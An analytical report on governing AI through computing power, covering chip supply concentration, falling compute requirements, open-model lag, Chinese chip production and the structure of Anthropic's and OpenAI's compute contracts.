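AI model weights are hard to control because they can be copied as easily as encryption software. But training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, is easier to control because it takes many thousands of specialised chips that have to be manufactured, delivered, powered and cooled.

### Four properties of computing power

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case for governing AI through its hardware, an idea Tim Hwang had raised in 2018. They identified four properties of compute that might make this work. It is detectable, because a large cluster of chips needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after publishing it. It is quantifiable,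 because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. Its supply is also concentrated, because very few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them, so a government has only a few suppliers to deal with.

The other inputs to AI are harder to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and engineers, unlike chips, have rights to privacy and free association. But Sastry and colleagues did not claim that controlling compute would be enough. Running one copy of a finished model takes little hardware, and some small, specialised models may also be dangerous. They added that the supply chain could change.

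### Who makes the chips and who owns them

So far the supply chain has stayed concentrated. The table combines two Epoch AI sources, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and a separate estimate of ownership. The percentages are for the end of 2025.

| Stage | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia designed the chips behind over 66% of AI computing power in use |
| Manufacture | TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
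| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker |
| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of computing power |

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of graphics chips for data centres at over 90%. The newer figure also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so comparing the two does not show that Nvidia's share has fallen. Ownership has become more concentrated, with the same five companies' share rising from 63% at the start of 2024.

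The usual unit for such comparisons is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022. Google holds about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million, or about 30% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so a list of owners is a poor guide to who is developing frontier models.

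Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but their total spending roughly indicates how much it costs to compete. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Only part of this spending pays for training, and even most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Most companies and many governments could not afford such sums, but a rich state could.

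### How well the properties hold up

Large data centres have remained detectable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and company statements, and did not require an inspection. The site has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

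Excluding buyers has proved harder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. That suggests a Chinese total of around 2 million, or a tenth of the world's, though the range is so wide that the true share could be quite different. The controls did not prevent large-scale smuggling, but they still left China with far less computing power than the American companies have.

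Comparing the computing power of different chips is harder than counting them. Analysts usually divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by peak arithmetic speed, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A regulator that measured only arithmetic speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

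### How quickly the requirement falls

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author acknowledges that his estimate might vary from day to day.

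One of the two main ways to estimate how fast the computation needed for a given AI capability falls is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least computation at each date, and fit a line through them. There are usually only a few such models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) obtained estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar method and set its own weights for the scores. MIRI advocates strict international limits on AI training, which it has more reason to want if the 60-fold figure is right.

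The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one such study of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The often-quoted figure of a threefold yearly reduction comes from this study. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false, and it covers little of the extra training that now teaches models to reason.

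The choice of rate makes an enormous difference over a few years. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today:

| Reduction per year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

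Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If the first model cost $100 million to train, matching it three years later would cost about $1.7 million at the threefold rate and $46,000 at the tenfold rate.

The fiftyfold rate in the bottom row of the table is hard to believe. It would mean that a developer could match one of today's best models with about a four-hundredth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much computation as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell two- to fivefold a year.

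There is also evidence against assuming that the computation needed for training falls at a constant rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less computation than its predecessor to reach a low standard but 29 times less to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated these results and attributed 88% of the improvement they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at large scale. If future advances follow the same pattern, each will save proportionally less as the requirement shrinks, and the table will overstate how far the requirement falls in later years. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and left out improvements in data, which may account for much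 of the progress.

One of those improvements is distillation, which is training a new model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the computation. Distillation requires somebody to first build the stronger model and let others use it, so part of the measured fall in requirements depends on how its developer provides access.

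### A fixed capability and the frontier

The table shows that the cost of reaching a fixed capability drops over time, which erodes control over that capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a rule based on training computation would have to cover smaller and smaller runs, and would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

Control of the frontier is different, because the leading developers also benefit from better methods and can combine them with more chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If that continues for three years while the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the leader's training run will grow from 10²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. A developer with 10²³ operations could then match the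 leader of three years earlier, but would have less than a hundred-thousandth of the current leader's computation.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the same division in past progress. At the frontier, training computation grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. Below the frontier, the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000. Methods still matter near the frontier, since developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computation they needed for the same result. The frontier remains controllable only while more computation produces more capability. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

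The kind of control that matters depends on the danger. Controlling frontier compute may help for many years if the danger is that a government or company will get far ahead of everyone else. It will not help for long if the danger is that a model with a certain ability could help an amateur make a weapon, because that ability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

### How long the best models stay exclusive

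People who can download a model do not have to train one. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves.

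*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

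CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two results are compatible, since closed models had improved rapidly that spring. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months comes from a different index, so it cannot show whether the gap has widened again.

These lags are much shorter than the years it would take for frontier training to fit an ordinary budget, even if its cost fell tenfold annually. Exclusive control of a capability usually ends when another well-equipped developer publishes its model's weights. Chip controls can influence whether such a developer exists, but not what it does with the finished model.

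### Running models instead of training them

A growing amount of computation goes into running models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between running models and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Developers can also substitute computation at the time of use for training, because a model that computes for longer before it answers can do as well as one with more training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate that producing each answer with a tenth of the computation takes about ten to a hundred times more training. The amount of training is therefore an imperfect guide to what a system can do, which is a problem for any law that uses it as a threshold.

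Serving millions of people still takes a huge number of chips, so whoever controls the chips can limit widespread use, but occasional use is much harder to limit. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both downloadable models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. It attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

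### Training in several places

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites rather than in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. A company that spreads a training run across several sites still controls the compute.

Decentralised training could make a bigger difference, but the runs so far have been small. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published run using methods that need little communication between sites produced a model with 72.7 billion parameters. It used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman expects much larger runs to be feasible and warns that they would weaken oversight based on finding big data centres, but this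 projection rests on experiments with far fewer machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it unclear whether such training can keep up with the frontier, but accepts that big runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Decentralised training is less efficient and needs more chips in total, so it threatens detection more than control over chip sales.

### Chinese chips

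Control over chip sales would weaken if China could make enough chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is much less powerful, so Huawei's total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of the estimate, the share is at most 6%.

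The analysts based their count of Huawei's chips on the memory it could obtain, including stockpiles and smuggled parts, because memory limits its production. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The comparison again depends on what is measured. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip but moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

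The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The think tank opposes such exports, but its calculation does not depend on that position. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power, so the shortage of chips has held them back less than the hardware figures suggest.

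### Where the concentration came from

All these measurements describe which forms of control are feasible and how that is changing, but they cannot be used to predict who will exercise control. Nvidia can ration its chips, a cloud company can turn away a developer, and the American or Dutch government can block an export. The same market shares are compatible with any of these actions, or with nobody using the power at all.

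A believer in contractual choice can also argue that earlier bargains and industrial policy produced the concentration. The history of EUV lithography is a good test, because ASML's monopoly is the narrowest point in the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues mention that the machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Researchers in Japan, the United States and Europe were working on the technique by the late 1980s. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium that paid about $250 million for research at three US government laboratories. Because the laboratories belonged to the government, Washington had a say in who could use the results. Washington let ASML take part in 1999, on conditions that included buying American components, but the Japanese manufacturers Nikon and Canon did not get the same access. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the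 last big American maker of lithography machines.

Contracts mattered again in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion to its research. The customers would depend on a single supplier, which was developing a machine that only a handful of companies would ever buy. The two sides shared the risk, much as Williamson would have predicted, and ASML stayed independent. Chipmakers did not use EUV machines for volume production until 2019.

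This history supports the view that choice determined which company won and which governments gained influence over it. It is much less clear that different policies would have produced many suppliers. Nikon built experimental EUV machines but gave up, and customers buy only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so the market might have supported only one or two manufacturers, given the cost of development, whatever the US government had decided. EUV is also not strictly indispensable. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, manages without it, but fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does.

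Earlier choices can still become constraints, as Winner argued about technology in general. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, anyone who wants the most efficient chips will have to buy from a supply chain that depends on ASML, even if ASML's monopoly was avoidable in 1999.

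## Contracts for frontier computing power

Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML because they were going to depend on it as their single supplier. Suppliers of computing power often do the reverse and buy shares in the AI developers that depend on them. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which the company had to describe its main contracts before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic filed the statement with the American securities regulator on 26 October and amended it three times in November.

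### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals differ widely, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because reporters counted different things. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters story based on a confidential draft, counted planned spending with six partners. The amendment of 10 November puts all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half is due after 2030.

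The commitments also differ in how binding they are. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum "regardless of actual usage". It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to remedy the breach. These are take-or-pay commitments, although Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

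Google's and Microsoft's minimums rose after the first filing. Google's went from $114.5 billion to at least $121.3 billion, a figure that *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes from the 10 November amendment. *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026), a report on the same amendment, gives $121.6 billion for Google and a rise from $44.9 billion to $49.2 billion for Microsoft. The terms for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, come from *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (每经网, 2026), which covers the October filing.

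| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Runs until | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's own (TPUs) | At least $121.3bn | 2033 | Exit only for serious breach |
| Amazon | Amazon's own (Trainium) | At least $110.0bn | 2036 | Exit only for serious breach |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $49.2bn | 2033 | Exit for serious breach; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered parts |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
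| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Payment as capacity arrives; Nscale still has to raise money |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3bn | 2034 | Payment as capacity arrives; $34.9bn depends on a data-centre lease |

Much of the SpaceX figure is not a firm commitment, because Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027 if it gave notice as early as possible. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026. If it left at the earliest date, it would owe at most six months' fees from December onwards, or $18.6 billion, which is less than a sixth of the headline amount.

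Some of the long contracts may also never take effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the first November amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion then committed was conditional or open to termination. The conditions include whether a supplier can obtain financing, facilities or permits. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due in the following year. SpaceX alone would charge that much in about six weeks, so most of the money is probably committed to suppliers that have yet to build anything.

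### Whether the terms follow asset specificity

Williamson's theory predicts long, firm contracts when a supplier invests in something it could not easily use for other customers. Custom chips and dedicated sites should therefore come with firm commitments, and standard Nvidia chips with short ones. The contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX fit this prediction. But Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda also supply Nvidia chips, and their contracts run for years. Anthropic's five-year lease of equipment based on Google's chips is shorter than its agreement to use Lambda's Nvidia chips.

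The type of chip may matter less to Anthropic than one would expect. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that the company runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD and describes them as "a single, fungible pool". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, recounts the years of investment in the software that moves work among these chips. One purpose of the software is to reduce dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic has in effect paid to make its computing power less specific, as Williamson and Tadelis thought firms could, but it still cannot move its work if no other supplier has chips to spare.

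The theory explains these contracts better if the relevant investment is the whole data centre. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) describes a contract for a site under development in Nueces County, Texas. Capacity built for one large customer is a dedicated asset, so Williamson would have expected a long contract. SpaceX, by contrast, trains its own models, and WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that it told investors it could serve both its own needs and its customers'. SpaceX therefore has another use for the chips if Anthropic leaves.

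This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one supplier with a short notice period. Williamson had already named dedicated assets, so the explanation was not invented to save the theory. A better test would compare several suppliers renting out existing chips with several building new sites, all at about the same time.

Prices provide a second test, because Williamson expected a supplier to charge less if the customer gave it some protection against being left with a specialised asset. Suppose a cloud company would lose $40 million if a customer left early, and there is a one-in-four chance of that. The company would have to charge an extra $10 million to cover the risk, and could drop that charge if the customer promised to stay.

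Anthropic's costs fit this pattern. Between July and September 2026 it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that computing cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter. Anthropic named the short-term capacity as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, along with $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations. But a chip shortage could also explain the premium, since anyone who needs chips immediately during a shortage will pay more. The premium would be better evidence for Williamson if it persisted once chips were plentiful.

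The leases of Google's chips show more directly who bears the risk that equipment will lose value. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that investors were raising about $36 billion in debt for a company that would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, agreed to support their resale value for the safest classes of that debt. Lenders evidently wanted protection in case the chips were worth little at the end of the lease. The chips could lose value because few others would want them, as Williamson's theory suggests, or because all AI chips age quickly.

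### What the suppliers stand to lose

Williamson's alternative to a merger was mutual exposure, in which the supplier has something at risk as well as the customer. Anthropic's suppliers have invested in it. Seven of them (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26.0 billion of stock alongside the public sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon values its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

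None of this gives the suppliers much control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon has agreed to own no more than 12% of the company and Google no more than 14.99%, although either can waive its own limit. The suppliers have a stake in Anthropic's success but cannot manage the company, which is close to what Williamson expected. Competition law may be another reason for limiting their control. The British competition authority examined Amazon's and Google's investments in 2024 and decided that neither qualified for a merger investigation.

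A supplier's shareholding in its customer discourages some kinds of hold-up much more than others. Suppose a supplier owns 15% of its customer and forces it to pay an extra $1 billion. The customer's value falls by $1 billion, so the supplier loses $150 million on its shares but is still $850 million better off. If the supplier instead gained $1 billion by withholding chips, and this cost the customer $10 billion, the supplier would lose $1.5 billion on its shares, more than it gained. With a 15% stake, hold-up becomes unprofitable when the customer's loss is more than about 6.7 times the supplier's gain. A supplier with this stake therefore has good reason to keep the customer in business but little reason to charge it a low price.

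The further financing that suppliers have promised is less clearly mutual. Google may provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would probably need it most. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Amazon can also collect on an older $6.2 billion loan by subtracting the debt from what it owes Anthropic. These terms protect the investors and, in Amazon's case, reward Anthropic for becoming more dependent on Amazon.

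Broadcom has taken on more risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for equipment. Broadcom charges for this risk. Interest at 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose both the money it is owed and a major customer.

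### Scarcity, rivalry and bargaining power

A simpler explanation for the mixture of contracts is that Anthropic took whatever capacity it could get. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools surprised the company, which scrambled to find capacity. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* reports that it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a supplier that had only just launched. A buyer with plenty of time would probably have chosen a company with a longer record.

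Anthropic's conduct towards Lambda also suggests that computing power is scarce. Lambda missed an agreed deadline for its data centre, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel $34.9 billion of the contract, but Anthropic said it had no intention of doing so. If alternatives had been abundant, it might have left or demanded a lower price, though it may have obtained some concession in private. Scarcity does not explain everything, because it affected all these contracts at once and their terms still differ.

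Alternatively, SpaceX may have insisted on short notice because it competes with Anthropic and may want the chips back for its own models. The arrangement is also risky for Anthropic because, as Cape Fear Advisors notes, SpaceX could withdraw in the spring of 2027, before much of the intended replacement capacity has arrived. But rivalry alone cannot explain the short notice, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have competing models and signed for between six and ten years. Rivalry may matter more when the supplier has no established cloud business to protect and has not invested in the customer. SpaceX was not one of the seven suppliers that bought stock alongside the public sale.

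The suppliers' bargaining power could explain why Anthropic carries so much of the risk. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed commitments with its sales. About 80% of those sales in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, many of whom can reduce their spending or leave at short notice. Anthropic also told investors that its big suppliers might put their own needs first and learn about its plans.

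If power were the main cause, however, weaker suppliers should have had to accept weaker commitments from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compares the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's revenue. Anthropic's business is worth about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue and 4.1% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but 63% of SpaceX's and 23 times Nscale's. Nscale needs Anthropic far more than Amazon does, yet its contract runs until 2033. The need to finance a new data centre is a better explanation, since lenders want to know that somebody will pay for it. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows the prices, and a weak supplier may have accepted a lower price instead of a shorter contract.

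### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on the cloud companies through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic will not own the data centres, though Forlini describes the arrangement as Anthropic setting up its own. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

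Other accounts of the filing give $161.2 billion for equipment leased from Broadcom. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. They differ by $36 billion, about the size of the deal that Augment described, so the smaller figure may leave out leases that have already begun.

Under the arrangement, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but waits to commit to particular chips until it knows what it needs. This fits the idea that different kinds of specificity call for different arrangements, since land and power take years to obtain and the best choice of chip may change in the meantime.

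Anthropic's growth may explain the timing, because in Williamson's model growth alone can move a firm closer to ownership. An equally good explanation is its wish to avoid depending on competitors, which Anthropic states openly. A company that can get chips without Google or Amazon has more bargaining power the next time it negotiates with them. If the cloud companies later offer Anthropic better terms for the same equipment, that would be good evidence that bargaining power shaped the earlier contracts.

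### Microsoft and OpenAI

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI have changed several times since 2019, so they are better evidence of what makes terms change than Anthropic's filings, which describe its contracts at one moment. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, its Azure cloud became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing. Microsoft also received rights to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system.

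| Date | Cloud computing | Microsoft's rights to the technology | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Azure is the only supplier | Licence to earlier technology; an exclusive licence to GPT-3 follows in 2020 | OpenAI's board decides when it exists, and the licence excludes it |
| January 2025 | Microsoft may match rival offers for new capacity | Largely unchanged | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | Microsoft loses that right; OpenAI promises to buy another $250bn of Azure services | Models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI | An independent panel must confirm any claim that it exists |
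| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive | Payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress |

The capability of OpenAI's models influenced the early changes. Microsoft obtained the exclusive GPT-3 licence after OpenAI had shown what the model could do, and made a much larger investment in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. The end of exclusivity in 2025 also had a technical cause, because OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build for it. But this did not determine the new terms, since Microsoft could have built more or released OpenAI completely instead of keeping a right to match other suppliers' offers.

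The October 2025 agreement is easier to explain by bargaining. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on this change, and it required Microsoft's consent. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, longer rights to the technology and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion in services from it. OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. No new level of AI capability required this exchange then. The April 2026 changes came two months after Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell some of OpenAI's products, which gave OpenAI a strong alternative to Microsoft.

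OpenAI's growing capability had helped it attract these alternatives, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. Still, the weaker party's terms improved when its other options did, as the bargaining explanation predicts. OpenAI was still paying Microsoft heavily, though. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that one set of OpenAI's accounts showed $34 billion in costs, nearly half of it paid to Microsoft.

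The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a kind of technological determinism, because Microsoft's rights were supposed to change automatically once OpenAI's technology reached a certain level. The companies renegotiated the consequences before anyone had declared that the level had been reached. They had already found the level hard to define. Press reports in 2024 described an agreement that tied AGI to a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit, which measures commercial success at least as much as capability. Giving the decision to a panel reduced OpenAI's ability to end Microsoft's rights by its own declaration, and the later change removed much of what depended on whether AGI had been reached.

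### Owners and renters

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, Meta owns most of the capacity it uses, and SpaceX owns Colossus 2. Neither the owners nor the renters have fallen far behind, which counts against the determinist view that frontier AI requires one form of ownership. For example, Lambert judged Meta's Muse Wonder to be about as good as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

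All five nevertheless need enormous computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion in September 2026, when the figure usually given for Anthropic was $517 billion. Renting lets a developer spread the cost over years and raise part of it from suppliers, but the developer still needs more than a few hundred chips. This need for scale is a technological constraint that excludes most potential developers, whether they want to rent or own.

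Deals for computing power support Williamson's argument that a company with a very large plant can sell the surplus to its rivals. In July 2026, Meta was in early talks to lease $10 billion of computing power to Anthropic and was building a cloud business to earn money from its data centres, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX already gets about a third of its revenue from a customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

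Money probably explains much of the difference. Google and Meta had profitable advertising businesses before they began building for frontier AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable income. A developer that rents because it cannot afford to buy has not freely chosen renting over ownership. Anthropic can now afford to buy more, because its sale of shares and the suppliers' purchase together raised about $117.6 billion for the company before fees. That is only 13% of its outstanding commitments, so it could buy some, but not all, of what it now rents. If Anthropic continues to lease even what it could afford to own, lack of money will be a less convincing explanation.

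A determinist could still make the broader claim that large private companies will control frontier computing power, whichever of them owns the chips. The contracts are consistent with this claim, since no public body is a party to any of the large ones. But they do not show that public ownership would fail. Anthropic pays its partners to find sites, arrange power and run the buildings, and a public owner could in principle hire companies to do the same work.

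### What the filings leave out

Contract documents are better evidence than press reports, but companies decide much of what outsiders can see in them. American rules let companies black out terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had removed the prices of groups of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's financing and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's financing. Without the prices, outsiders cannot check whether a supplier charged less in return for a longer commitment. The 33 exhibits include financing agreements and a chip lease, but Rijo does not list the cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX among them. Outsiders know those contracts mainly from Anthropic's summaries.

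Some relationships barely appear in company filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years. The rules on disclosing dealings with major shareholders focus on those with votes, so they do not cover suppliers that hold non-voting stock.

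In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, using documents the agency had compelled the companies to provide. They found that some agreements required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. A shareholding with this condition is partly a discount on computing power, and is weaker evidence that the cloud company has put its own money at risk.

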